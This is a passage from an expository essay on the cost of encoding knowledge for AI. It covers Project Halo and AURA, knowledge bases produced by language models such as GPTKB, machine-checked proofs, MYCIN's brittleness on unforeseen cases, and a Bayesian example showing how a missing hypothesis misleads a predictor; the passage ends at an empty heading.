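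Most of Ontoprise's failures were modelling errors, in which an engineer had encoded the chemistry wrongly or not at all. One correct answer lost marks because a typing error stopped its explanation from appearing. SRI also had modelling errors, and blamed much of the problem on engineers who didn't know chemistry. For example, they had encoded a rule that only positive ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons), which any chemist would have recognised as false.

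The second large group at Ontoprise was questions of an unexpected type. Its system could calculate the acidity of a solution from a constant that measures the strength of the acid, but it could not calculate the constant from the acidity. A student who has learned the equation can do both. In an ordinary rule-based program, someone has to foresee that a user will want the second calculation.

None of the three systems could answer certain questions. One was about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. The systems represented the two numbers differently, but they had no method for comparing the representations. Another was about why the usual formula gives a pH above 7, as if for a base, when applied to a very dilute weak acid. The formula fails there because it ignores the ions that water contributes. To answer, a program would have to treat its own method as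 fallible, and UT Austin's Knowledge Systems Group considered the inability to do this one of the most intriguing gaps that the exam exposed.

### Scientists at the keyboard

Because engineers who didn't know chemistry were slow and made mistakes, Vulcan started a second phase in 2004 to build tools that would let scientists enter the knowledge themselves. The best system to come out of it was AURA, built by the same partners as SRI's pilot entry. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reports how AURA did in biology, chemistry and physics.

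A biologist using AURA highlighted a paragraph of the textbook and drew a diagram of it, with boxes for concepts such as "cell" and "ribosome" and labelled arrows for relations such as "has part". AURA turned the diagram into logic. One short paragraph on what all cells have in common produced a rule with eight kinds of object, and the biologist first had to create entries for plasma membrane, cytosol, chromosome and others. The textbook calls ribosomes "tiny", so the biologist had to specify in the diagram what they are tiny compared with, as Lenat's team had to do for the wings of grebes. A biologist who needed a new relation had to ask a knowledge engineer to design it and add it to a shared library.

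AURA also filled in some details the scientists left out. If a chemist drew water twice, each time with its ions, and marked the two as the same, AURA treated the matching ions as the same too. This inference isn't logically guaranteed, but Gunning and colleagues found that it rarely caused errors and spared the scientists a lot of tedious detail.

For the main test, the University of Colorado Denver recruited nine people who knew their science well but knew nothing about AI. They got 20 hours of training and about 120 hours to encode the material, which was 44 pages for biology. Three scientists who had worked with the developers for months did the same job with far more time. Other people, mostly undergraduates, then asked the finished knowledge bases questions.

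The experienced scientists' knowledge bases answered more than 70% of the practice questions, which the scientists had seen while building them. On all the new questions, the score fell to 47% in biology and 18% in chemistry. The chemist had tuned the knowledge base too closely to the practice set, and users could not enter step-by-step procedures into AURA, though some of the questions required them.

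The clearest figures on labour come from biology, where the test used 50 new questions chosen to suit what AURA could do:

| Who entered the knowledge | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained biologist | 120 | 21% |
| The same biologist, continuing | 300 | 60% |
| Experienced biologist, limited time | 120 | 60% |
| Experienced biologist, full time | about 600 | 76% |

Each row after the first describes a single person, so the exact numbers don't mean much. It is believable, though, that practice with the tool mattered a lot and that the last 16 points took 480 hours. Six hundred hours for 44 pages is almost 14 hours a page, or about $680 at the $50 an hour that Liu estimated for Cycorp's staff. That is far below the pilot's $10,000, but it counts only the biologist's time and leaves out the software, the shared library and the engineers who were on hand to help.

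Three biologists trained by a firm in India, working together on the same pages, produced a knowledge base that scored 75% on all the new questions, against 47% for the one built by SRI's own expert. Gunning and colleagues welcome this result cautiously, because the two groups worked under different conditions.

Some of the work had moved to the people asking the questions. AURA accepted only a simplified English, so a one-line physics problem about an accelerating car became five short sentences. It did not accept words like "probably" and "mostly", because its logic could not represent them. Users split each multiple-choice question into separate questions, dropped irrelevant details, such as the microscope someone had used to look at a cell, and supplied the common sense that AURA lacked. Because they already knew the right answers, they could also tell when to rephrase a question and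 try again, so the scores are an upper limit.

### From entering text to learning from it

No AURA knowledge base scored above 80%, even on questions its author had seen in advance. Diagrams, complex processes and everyday physics were still missing. Vulcan nevertheless went ahead with a full biology textbook, and the result was Inquire, an electronic edition that answered students' questions from an AURA knowledge base. In 2013 Vinay Chaudhri's group at SRI reported a first controlled experiment, in which community-college students who used Inquire did better than students with the same book on paper or as an ordinary e-book. This is good evidence that a partial knowledge base can help people study, but weaker evidence about how much biology Inquire's knowledge base contained, because students can benefit from the answers it does give and look up the rest.

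Allen's next venture, the Allen Institute for AI, launched in 2014. Its Aristo project continued with school science exams but drew much of its knowledge from text by automatic methods. AURA's designers had considered automatic reading and rejected it because they expected no such method to come near the precision their logic needed. The labour of encoding by hand may explain why Allen's researchers would accept less precision. At 14 hours a page, one person would need about eight years to encode a 1,200-page textbook, and that is only one introductory book in a science that keeps changing.

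### What a learner would still have to pay for

The money in Project Halo went on three kinds of work: translating sentences into a formal language, finding the background knowledge the sentences left out, and checking the result. A scientist AI would avoid most of the translation, because its statement-variables are ordinary sentences and it can attach probabilities to them, whereas AURA had to forbid the word "probably". It would still need sentences with a definite meaning. For example, the chemists' law about precipitates is true of solutions in water but doubtful elsewhere, so its probability depends on which circumstances the network interprets it as covering.

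Nobody would have to type in the missing background either. A network trained on enough chemistry could learn that precipitates need a liquid, because this helps explain when chemists mention precipitates and when they don't. The drawback is that the network would not store the assumption as a separate entry. After the question about 300 °C, SRI's engineers could find the faulty assumption and add the missing condition, but the builders of a Predictor would see only a wrong probability unless the Explainer proposed the relevant statement.

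Checking would still take a lot of expert work. For 70 pages, the pilot needed a professor to write new questions, three chemists to mark the answers and a panel to compare translations. AURA scored above 70% on familiar chemistry questions but 18% on new ones, which shows how misleading a test can be when the builders have seen it. A scientist AI would need the same kind of examiners in every field where people meant to rely on it. They would have to keep writing new questions, because any published exam could end up in the next version's training data.

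## Do language models remove the cost of writing knowledge down?

Language models have made writing knowledge down almost free. Project Halo paid about $10,000 for each page of chemistry. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a whole knowledge base that cost $6,992, in which a language model wrote all 38.4 million statements. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck remains because writing was only part of a knowledge engineer's work. An engineer who added an assertion to Cyc also had to settle which things its terms referred to, keep it from repeating or contradicting what was already there, and make sure it was true. Language models have helped less with these other jobs, and checking is now by far the most expensive.

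### Producing statements

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They started with one name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for facts about him as triples, one of which linked Bush to MIT. Their program then asked the model which objects in the triples were named things, requested facts about each of those, and continued for ten rounds. After 27 hours it had collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million things, which the group called GPTKB.

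*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with the larger GPT-4.1. For GPTKB 2.0 (2026), the group used GPT-5.1 to produce the facts and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to sort them.

| Version | Triples | Cost of model calls | Cost per 1,000 triples | Share found true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | 101 million | $3,500 | 3.5 cents | 31% |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | 100 million | $14,000 | 14 cents | 75% |
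| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | 38.4 million | $6,992 | 18 cents | 94.5% |

The last column exaggerates the progress because the tests differed. In 2024 a second language model compared each sampled triple with five snippets from a web search. It rated 7% of the triples false and 61% merely plausible, meaning the snippets were consistent with them but didn't confirm them. In 2026 people checked 200 triples against web pages. But better models do produce more accurate statements. When Hu and colleagues gave several models the same test in 2024, GPT-4o-mini scored 38% and the much larger GPT-4o scored 78%. They estimated that a full run with GPT-4o would have cost $825,000, so prices have also fallen a lot since then.

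In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) contrasted the 75% accuracy of GPTKB version 1.5 with the 90.2% that the same model had scored on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. GPTKB collects whatever the model returns, without the preselected questions of a benchmark, so it is closer to what someone building a knowledge base would get.

The number of triples is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, restricted the method to small topics so that a run might finish. On ancient Babylon, GPT-4.1-mini finished every run with English prompts, after about three hours and 11,700 triples. With Italian, German and French prompts, it still hadn't finished after four days, when they stopped it. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples by then, mostly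 invented. Another model, Teuken, kept adding the syllable "mu" to the name of a Babylonian king, and the program counted each longer name as a new entity.

Even the runs that finished differed. Ten runs with identical settings produced knowledge bases of similar size, but only about a third of the names found by two runs combined appeared in both. Counting close matches in meaning raised the agreement to 58%. Famous subjects recurred more reliably than obscure ones. A knowledge base built this way is therefore a sample of what the model can produce, and a second sample would contain many other statements.

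The content is also lopsided. People make up 19% of the entities in version 1.5, and when Ghosh and colleagues sorted 1,000 random entities by subject, 0.2% belonged to science. The program queries the model only about named things, so nothing leads it to record that half a table isn't a table. Cyc's engineers spent much of their time on such general knowledge, whereas Wikidata's volunteers had already made facts about films and footballers easy to get. Still, 36.8% of the entities in a sample from GPTKB 2.0 were missing from Wikidata, and human checkers confirmed that about nine in ten of the missing ones exist.

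### Fixing what the words refer to

"Munich" is the name of both a city and a 2005 film. Early versions of GPTKB mostly identified things by name, so they confused different things that shared a name and created separate entries for one thing that had several names. The 2024 version has five entries for the river Elbe. Three give its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091.

GPTKB 2.0 gives every entity a number and a short description as well as a name. Suppose the model returns the triple "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich". The program looks up the five stored entities with the most similar names and shows the model their descriptions along with the triple. If the only Munich in the store is the capital of Bavaria, the model should answer that none fits, since a city can't be an actor's notable work. The model then writes a description of the film, and the program compares it with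 the descriptions of other entities that have exactly the same name. This second comparison is meant for names like "Faculty of Law", which 309 different entities share.

This reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. Hu and colleagues checked 100 pairs of entities that shared a name, and the program had been right to separate every pair. They also checked 100 cases in which it had matched a new name to an existing entity, and nine were wrong. The eurozone has 21 members, but a simpler version that relied on names alone listed 365, and GPTKB 2.0 lists 30. Hu and colleagues attribute the excess to confusion between countries and their governments.

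Working out which entity each mention referred to took far longer than producing facts. Each decision changes the list of entities that later decisions must consider, and if the program handles two mentions of a new entity at the same time, it creates two entries. Making 38 million decisions one after another would have taken about a year. The group cut this to 70 days by processing familiar names in parallel and holding back rare ones. Per triple, that is still about 160 times as long as the 2024 run, though the ratio is rough and the two runs used different models.

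Facts are easier to check when their subjects are clearly identified. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) had an automatic judge with web search assess 1,000 triples, and it rated 92.8% true and 0.5% false. When the descriptions of the subjects were hidden, the share rated true fell to 80% and the share rated false rose to 7.7%. The triples had not changed, but the judge could no longer tell, for example, which Munich a triple was about. A scientist AI's variables are named by sentences and have no entity numbers, so each sentence has to include any detail needed to identify its subject.

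### Duplicates, contradictions and categories

If Ann is Bob's spouse, then Bob is Ann's spouse. The 2024 version of GPTKB has 318,000 triples about spouses, but only 8,000 of them have a matching triple in the other direction. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages that version 1.5 recorded in only one direction and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing spouse name. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, no name in 13%, and a wrong name in the rest.

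A single hand-written rule would supply every missing half, which is a good reason to keep an inference engine next to the model. But the rule needs clean relations. Version 1.5 automatically merged relations with similar names, including "founder" and "founder of". An engine could conclude from the merged relation that a company founded its founder. In more than 4,000 triples about families, the program also switched between real people and fictional characters. For example, it gave the Alexander Hamilton of the musical *Hamilton* the historical Eliza Hamilton as his wife.

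Models can build ontologies too, with mixed results. For the 2024 version, GPT-4o-mini drafted a set of top-level categories, then placed 4,715 classes under them one at a time, starting with the most general. A second model judged 64% of the links between class and superclass correct. Errors in these links spread, because everything in a class inherits what is true of the classes above it. If mistakes were independent, a chain of three links would be entirely correct only about a quarter of the time. The newest version does better at the simpler task of merging duplicate classes, with 87% of sampled merges correct.

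Most scientific claims don't fit into triples. Recording how far Chemnitz is from Dresden takes two cities and a distance, but a triple has room for only two of the three. GPT-5.1 worked around this by creating a relation called "distanceToDresden" with the value 75 km. A person can understand that relation, but a program has no way to connect it with distances to other cities. GPTKB 2.0 has 207,633 relations, many of them made this way. As King points out, scientific statements also involve negation, uncertainty, time and experimental conditions, which require a richer logic.

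King would rather translate papers than question a model about what it learned in training. He cites materials science experiments in which language models turned papers into structured records of materials, the impurities deliberately added to them, and their properties. The models still had trouble with complicated tables and figures, and with conditions that the paper left unstated. Unstated conditions were also a problem in Project Halo, where the chemists' law about precipitates didn't mention the liquid.

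### The new price of a statement

A triple in GPTKB 2.0 cost 0.018 cents, or 0.019 cents per true triple. Cyc's average of $6.70 per assertion is about 37,000 times as much, but many of Cyc's assertions are rules that apply to whole classes of things. It is fairer to compare triples with the simple facts that an intelligence specialist entered into Cycorp's terrorism database. Those facts cost at least 50 cents each, about 2,700 times as much as a triple. Hu and colleagues put the cost of the 2024 version of GPTKB at a hundredth of a cent per correct triple. They compared this with the estimates in Paulheim's *How much is a triple?* (2018), which were $2 to $6 for projects that relied on manual work and 1 to 15 cents for automated ones.

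These prices cover only the calls to the model, not the researchers' salaries, the model's training or the labour of everyone who wrote its training text. Adding those costs would not close a gap of several thousandfold for someone who already has access to a model.

Checking the triples closes the cost gap between language models and Cyc. Suppose a person earns $50 an hour and needs one minute to look up a triple. Each check then costs 83 cents, and checking all of GPTKB 2.0 would take 320 person-years and cost $32 million, about 4,600 times what it cost to produce the triples. At Cycorp, the person who entered an assertion usually knew that it was true, so the cost of writing it already included much of the checking.

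Checking a sample takes much less work, and it is enough to estimate the error rate. In the human test of GPTKB 2.0, four of the 200 triples were false. If that rate holds throughout, the knowledge base has about 770,000 false triples, and the sample doesn't help find them. Someone who wants a rough picture of what a model has learned can tolerate these errors, but a hospital that wants to derive treatments from the triples can't, because one false triple can invalidate every conclusion that depends on it.

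Updating raises the same difficulty. The triples reflect what GPT-5.1 learned before its training ended, and Hu and colleagues say that bringing them up to date requires either a new run with a newer model or separate machinery for finding stale facts. A new run would cost little, but it would return a different selection of statements, and the checks on the old ones would no longer cover it. (Editing single facts inside a trained model is another option, with difficulties of its own.)

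### When a program can do the checking

In mathematics, checking can take almost as little work as writing. A proof in the language Lean consists of steps so small that a short, trusted program can test each one against fixed rules of logic. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the 17-million-line proof with the company's model, Claude. At one line a minute, a person would need about 140 working years to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A version of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

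Nobody has to trust AlphaProof, because the proof checker will reject every bad argument it tries. People still need to read the formal statement of the problem to make sure the proof addresses the intended question and not an easier one, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. An argument in ordinary mathematical prose takes experts far longer to check. For example, in 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers then checked and simplified the argument.

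Software offers a similar opportunity. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Experts had earlier spent 20 person-years verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, but the new proofs cover narrower properties. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover longer inputs, and someone had to decide that this property was worth proving.

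According to King, such a check can prove that a prediction follows from a model of the world, but not that the model is accurate. For example, Lean could confirm that a compound with a certain structure must absorb a certain colour of light if a given equation holds, but finding out whether a particular compound has that structure would take a laboratory experiment.

### What checks a claim about the world?

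GPT-4.1 usually guessed when it lacked a fact in a test by Ghosh and colleagues, who asked it for the missing spouses in marriages it had recorded in only one direction. Of the 91 spouses it failed to name correctly, it gave a wrong name for 78 (86%) and left 13 blank. Such marriages are probably an unusually hard test.

How often a model guesses matters a great deal for a knowledge base. If a model can correctly answer 70 questions out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, it gives 18 wrong answers, so about one in five of its statements is false. If it guesses wrongly on only 10% of the rest, it gives three wrong answers and leaves 27 questions blank. Choosing a cautious model is therefore an easy way to cut errors, but the guessing rate doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right, and even the cautious model would leave false statements scattered among the true ones.

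Comparing statements with web pages catches many of these errors. GPTKB used this test and counted a statement as true if web pages supported it. But if a mistake is common on the web, the model may have learned it in training, and the pages will then confirm it.

Stored knowledge could serve as a second filter, which is one attraction of pairing language models with Cyc. Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy AI to detect contradictions between statements and to state wild guesses less confidently than well-supported conclusions. One of their example rules is that every person has a biological mother who is older than they are. Given both birth dates, Cyc could use that rule to reject a language model's claim that a woman was the biological mother of someone older than her.

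Such a filter catches only some kinds of mistake. Version 1.5 of GPTKB lists William McKinley, the American president who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. Common sense can rule out a dead man as the current holder of a seat, but it can't show that the district should have been the 17th. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, 32 of 50 triples that the auditors could not confirm had this second kind of error, a real subject with a wrong but related object. Such statements tend to be consistent with everything else in the store.

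King is more optimistic. He argues that language models can now overcome the knowledge acquisition bottleneck and that "certified scientific knowledge can now be generated at scale". In his plan, a model extracts claims from papers, with their conditions and sources, and translates them into a formal language. Other programs match the terms to existing ontologies, check the result for type and logic errors, and link each claim to its evidence. Contradictions and doubtful claims go to human reviewers or the laboratory, and only verified claims enter the knowledge base.

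The plan would probably catch many translation errors. For example, SRI's false rule about Lewis acids was well formed and might have passed a logic test, but a program that compared it with the textbook could have found the mistake. If the textbook itself had been wrong, the comparison would have missed the error. Catching that kind of error depends on the reviewers and the laboratory, whose work has not become thousands of times cheaper. The cost of the plan depends mostly on how many claims would need them, and King does not estimate this.

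### Recording who said what

Contextualization would let a scientist AI put off much of this checking. A program would only need to check the paper to confirm that it makes a claim, and the Predictor would judge the claim itself later. This saves work compared with King's plan, where somebody has to settle a doubtful claim before it enters the store.

Although GPTKB is cheap, it could not supply the records. It keeps a history of how the program identified each entity, but it attaches no evidence to the facts. A careful pipeline would have to record each of the 38 million triples as a GPT-5.1 output from 2026, and the model cannot identify the origin of any of them. The pipeline would need to work from original documents and preserve the author, place and date of each claim.

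Bengio and colleagues intend the process to be automatic but have so far given only requirements for it. A language model is the obvious tool, but the results from GPTKB suggest it would struggle to decide whether two papers refer to the same compound. This is the same kind of task as deciding whether two names refer to the same river, and the program that built GPTKB got 9% of those mergers wrong.

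Mistakes about what counts as a fact would do more harm. The design treats every recorded observation as true, so if the pipeline files a false claim as a measurement, no later evidence can lower its probability. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checks on data quality and more frequent abstention where safety is at stake. But if one record in 10,000 were a misfiled claim, a dataset of a billion records would contain 100,000 false observations. Filing doubtful cases as communication acts reduces that number but leaves the Predictor with fewer facts to use in judging what people say.

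## Why did expert systems fail on cases nobody had foreseen?

A program can reason from true statements and still give terrible advice. Specialists had checked most of the rules in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, and the programs often did well on the kinds of cases those specialists had in mind. Outside that range they failed abruptly, with no sign in the output that anything was wrong. MYCIN, the Stanford program for bacterial infections, illustrates both the successes and the failures because its builders tested it unusually carefully.

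### Ten patients with meningitis

An earlier trial of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because it was unblinded, which left room for bias, and because the specialists disagreed about the right treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) blinded the next trial by mixing MYCIN's advice with advice from human doctors. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. The ten had to include at least one bacterial, one viral, one fungal and one tuberculous case.

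MYCIN and eight people each prescribed treatment for every patient from a written summary of the case. The people were five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student, and they could take as long as they liked and look things up. The treatment the hospital had actually given was the tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, judged the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge thought it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative.

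| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases accepted by most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80, so the result is better read as a draw with the specialists than as a win. Its 65% understates how good the advice was, because the judges often disagreed. In one of the three cases where a majority of judges did not approve MYCIN's advice, four of the eight had prescribed exactly the same drug. MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly. The hospital's doctors had given two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or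 none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation, but how the cases were chosen matters more for the question of brittleness. Every patient had meningitis, which the team had extended MYCIN's rules to cover. Someone had already established that each patient fell within the program's scope, so the trial couldn't show what MYCIN would do with a patient outside it.

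### Cholera, a rusty car and gravity

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, describes telling MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and the patient would probably die long before the treatment ended.

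McCarthy didn't think a doctor would be fooled, since any doctor would see that the diarrhoea needed treatment as well. He complained that MYCIN worked only if its user supplied the common sense and understood the program's limits. He called such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and usually don't recognise their own limitations. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) likewise observe in *Expert Systems* that the explicit rules in programs like MYCIN often leave out the limits of the knowledge they contain.

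MYCIN had one defence against unfamiliar cases, which was to reject words it didn't know. The program was finished before medicine understood Legionnaires' disease, but when a user typed in a bacterium that wasn't on its list, it replied "unrecognized response". MYCIN accepted the cholera case because it had an entry for every word the user typed, and only the situation was new.

The most famous example of brittleness is a medical program that diagnoses a car with measles. *From Cyc to Intelligent Assistant*, by Panton and colleagues, repeats a version from a book by Lenat and R. V. Guha, in which a user tells a skin-disease program about a 1969 Chevrolet. The program asks whether the body has spots and what colour they are, and the user truthfully answers that they are reddish brown. The paper also describes a program that approves a car loan for an applicant who is eighteen years old and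 has held the same job for twenty years. These stories are probably better taken as illustrations than as records of real failures. When Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) brought up the spotted car in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, they wrote only that a diagnosis program "might decide" it had measles.

TALE-SPIN, a program that James Meehan wrote at Yale in the mid-1970s to generate stories about animals, wasn't an expert system, but it also applied hand-written rules, and some of its results were absurd. *Off the Beaten Plot*, by Montfort and Kusnick, reprints one of its tales, about a thirsty ant who walks to a river. It ends with "Henry slipped and fell in the river. Gravity drowned." Meehan had represented gravity as a character to make things fall, so it could drown in a river as other characters could. Meehan wrote on Grand Text Auto in 2006 that he pinned such "mis-spun tales" to the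 corridor walls to amuse his colleagues and gave them a chapter in his dissertation. Anybody could see that these stories were wrong, but an expert system's mistakes can be harder to notice because a wrong prescription looks much like a right one.

### How a rule fails without warning

The cholera case shows the mechanism most clearly. A simplified version goes like this:

1. A specialist tells the knowledge engineer that two weeks of tetracycline clears a certain kind of infection. This is true of the patients the specialist is thinking of, all of whom will live long enough for the drug to work.
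2. The engineer writes down the conditions that distinguish one of these patients from another, such as the organism, the site of infection and any allergies. Survival for two weeks doesn't distinguish them, so it doesn't go into the rule.
3. A patient arrives who will die of fluid loss within days. The program has no way to record this. According to McCarthy, MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death.
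4. Every condition that the engineer did write down holds, so the rule applies, and the program prints its recommendation in the usual form.

MYCIN attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses, covering which organism was causing the infection. That uncertainty disappeared when a user reported the organism as known. The system had no measure of whether its rules suited the case at all.

MYCIN also did not predict what its treatment would do. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy points out that nobody could ask it what would happen if a patient took penicillin, or when the patient might go home. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about consequences, but the rules contained only their conclusions. A program that predicted the course of the illness might at least have been able to represent the fluid loss. McCarthy adds that researchers then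 had no good way to represent two simultaneous processes, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient loses water.

Lenat and Feigenbaum describe a program that schedules work on a factory's milling machines. It treats each machine as available or unavailable, because the factory's own schedulers do. If somebody accidentally drills a hole through a machine's base plate, people can work out that the machine will still do for large parts but that small ones may fall through, even if they have never thought about such an accident. The program can't work this out because it has no information about plates, holes or the sizes of parts. Its builders sensibly left those details out because they would have slowed down every ordinary decision.

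When users found such gaps, engineers repaired them. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that as many again would bring a program most of the way to expert level. After that, each new rule dealt with a rarer case. Repairing gaps as they are found works well when mistakes do little harm and somebody notices them. It can't help the first patient whose case the rules don't cover, and testing may not reveal the gap beforehand, because test cases tend to come from people who share the builders' idea of what is normal.

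### Missing knowledge, missing context or missing experience

Lenat said the programs failed because they had too little general knowledge to fall back on. He and Feigenbaum compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a sheer drop at the edge, meaning that it performed well within its specialty and failed abruptly outside it. People also do worse outside their specialty, but their performance declines more gradually. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on the analogy between current and water, and finally on the knowledge that hitting a device sometimes helps. Lenat and colleagues had proposed in 1985 that Cyc should fall back on general knowledge in the same way, and should also draw on distant subjects. For instance, it might apply rules about containing an enemy to containing an infection.

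Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that joining many expert systems together would not provide this breadth, because each one simplified time, place and belief to suit its own task, and the simplifications clashed. McCarthy argued that the form of the knowledge also limited how it could be used, since a rule like MYCIN's contains a fact only as a step in one particular procedure. People can use the same fact for many purposes. For example, they can use the fact that colliding objects make a noise to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one they heard or explain a silence.

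General knowledge clearly would fix the famous examples. A program with the assertions that only living things catch diseases and that cars aren't alive can reject a disease diagnosis for the Chevrolet. But people tell that story because the missing fact is obvious afterwards, and Cyc's record suggests that there are very many obvious facts. Despite its broad knowledge, Cyc lacked facts within the areas it covered as well as outside them. Vaughan Pratt told Stanford Magazine that when he questioned Cyc in 1994, it had an entry for the eight-ounce portions that soup comes in but not for the fact that people die without food. Finney adds that Cyc covered the Earth's atmosphere but not the fact that the sky is blue.

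Pratt saw only an early version of Cyc, but nobody has published a test of Lenat's central claim, that a system with Cyc's general knowledge fails less badly on unforeseen cases than one without it. Even the hospital project in Cleveland, which reused many existing assertions, doesn't show how Cyc handles questions its engineers didn't prepare for.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s on, thought that writing down more facts would never be enough. In his view, people recognise what matters in a situation through skill and familiarity, most of which doesn't consist of facts. If engineers write this background down as facts, the program needs more facts to determine when those are relevant, and so on without end. In his 1991 reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum, Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a statement's meaning depends partly on how and where someone uses it, so a system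 can store the statement without storing its meaning. Cyc's builders had met a mild form of this problem when they had to change "hard" to "hard for a solid fuel".

Cyc's history fits Dreyfus's argument, since people were still checking and adding assertions by hand after almost four decades. It fits equally well with the view that common sense is finite but much bigger than Lenat expected. Language models are better evidence, because they usually interpret "hard" correctly without anyone having listed the contexts, and they answer that cars don't get measles. This suggests that Dreyfus was right to doubt the list, but that a machine can handle a good deal of context without one.

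Another explanation is that the programs never learned from the results of their advice. McCarthy noticed that MYCIN's variables didn't range over patients, so it could not compare two patients and would be hard to modify to learn from experience. If a hundred cholera patients had died after following its advice, its rules would have stayed the same until an engineer changed them. Lenat expected learning to come only after people had written a large store of knowledge by hand. Cyc never took over its own learning, so it provides almost no evidence about whether learning cures brittleness. Language models acquire a great deal of common sense from text alone, which is evidence against the claim that the hand-written store must come first. But a program that learns can still be as wrong about cases unlike its data as MYCIN was about cases its rules didn't cover.

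### When every hypothesis leaves out the cause

A scientist AI would not be limited by its vocabulary as MYCIN was. Bengio and colleagues assume that some available model of the world is correct because their models can be computer programs of any length. By the Church–Turing thesis, a program can carry out any calculation that a person could do step by step. The available models therefore include every known scientific theory, as well as a theory that includes fluid loss.

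The trained network, however, only approximates the posterior over this collection, and the Explainer proposes only a few statements at a time. Even if the right model exists in principle, every hypothesis that affects the answer may omit the relevant cause. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even the exact posterior can be wrong if the set of models lacks a correct one, there is too little data, or the prior is bad.

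An invented example with cholera shows what happens then. The question is whether a patient who takes an antibiotic will recover, and there are three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Recovery with a fluid drip | Recovery without a drip |
|---|---|---|
| Strong drug | 99% | 99% |
| Weak drug | 60% | 60% |
| Fluids matter | 99% | 50% |

The last is true, but suppose the system has only the first two and starts them at even odds. Fifty patients take the drug in a hospital where everybody gets a drip, and all fifty recover. Each recovery multiplies the odds in favour of the strong drug by 0.99/0.6, or 1.65, so after fifty the odds are about 75 billion to one. The next patient is in a village with no drips. The system predicts a 0.99 probability of recovery, but the true probability is 0.5.

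This is the cholera rule's problem in probabilistic form. The drip never varied in the data, so leaving it out didn't make the hypothesis fit any worse. Checking the hypothesis against past cases wouldn't reveal the omission, because it fits them extremely well.

Suppose ten patients go without a drip and five of them die. The weak-drug hypothesis fits these ten far better, but it fits the first fifty so badly that the strong-drug hypothesis is still favored by about 8,900 to one. The prediction for the next patient without a drip is still 0.99. Bayes' rule only compares the available hypotheses, so a hypothesis that explains the deaths very badly can keep almost all the probability if its rival fits the data as a whole even worse.

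Now add the hypothesis that fluids matter. Let it take ten more bits to write down than the strong-drug hypothesis, so that it starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. These are the predictions for a patient without a drip:

| Data so far | "Fluids matter" unavailable | "Fluids matter" available |
|---|---|---|
| 50 recoveries with a drip | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same, plus 10 patients without a drip, 5 of whom die | 0.99 | 0.50 |

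In the first row, having the right hypothesis makes almost no difference, because the data can't distinguish it from the simpler one and the prior favours the simpler one. In the second row, ten patients are enough to favour the right hypothesis by about 10,000 to one. Bengio and colleagues' assumption that a correct model exists therefore gives little protection until the relevant condition has varied in the data, but a lot after that.

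A real Predictor would have read that cholera patients need fluids, so it would give that hypothesis far more weight than 1/1,024. The example still matters for causes that nobody has written about.

### Would the system notice?

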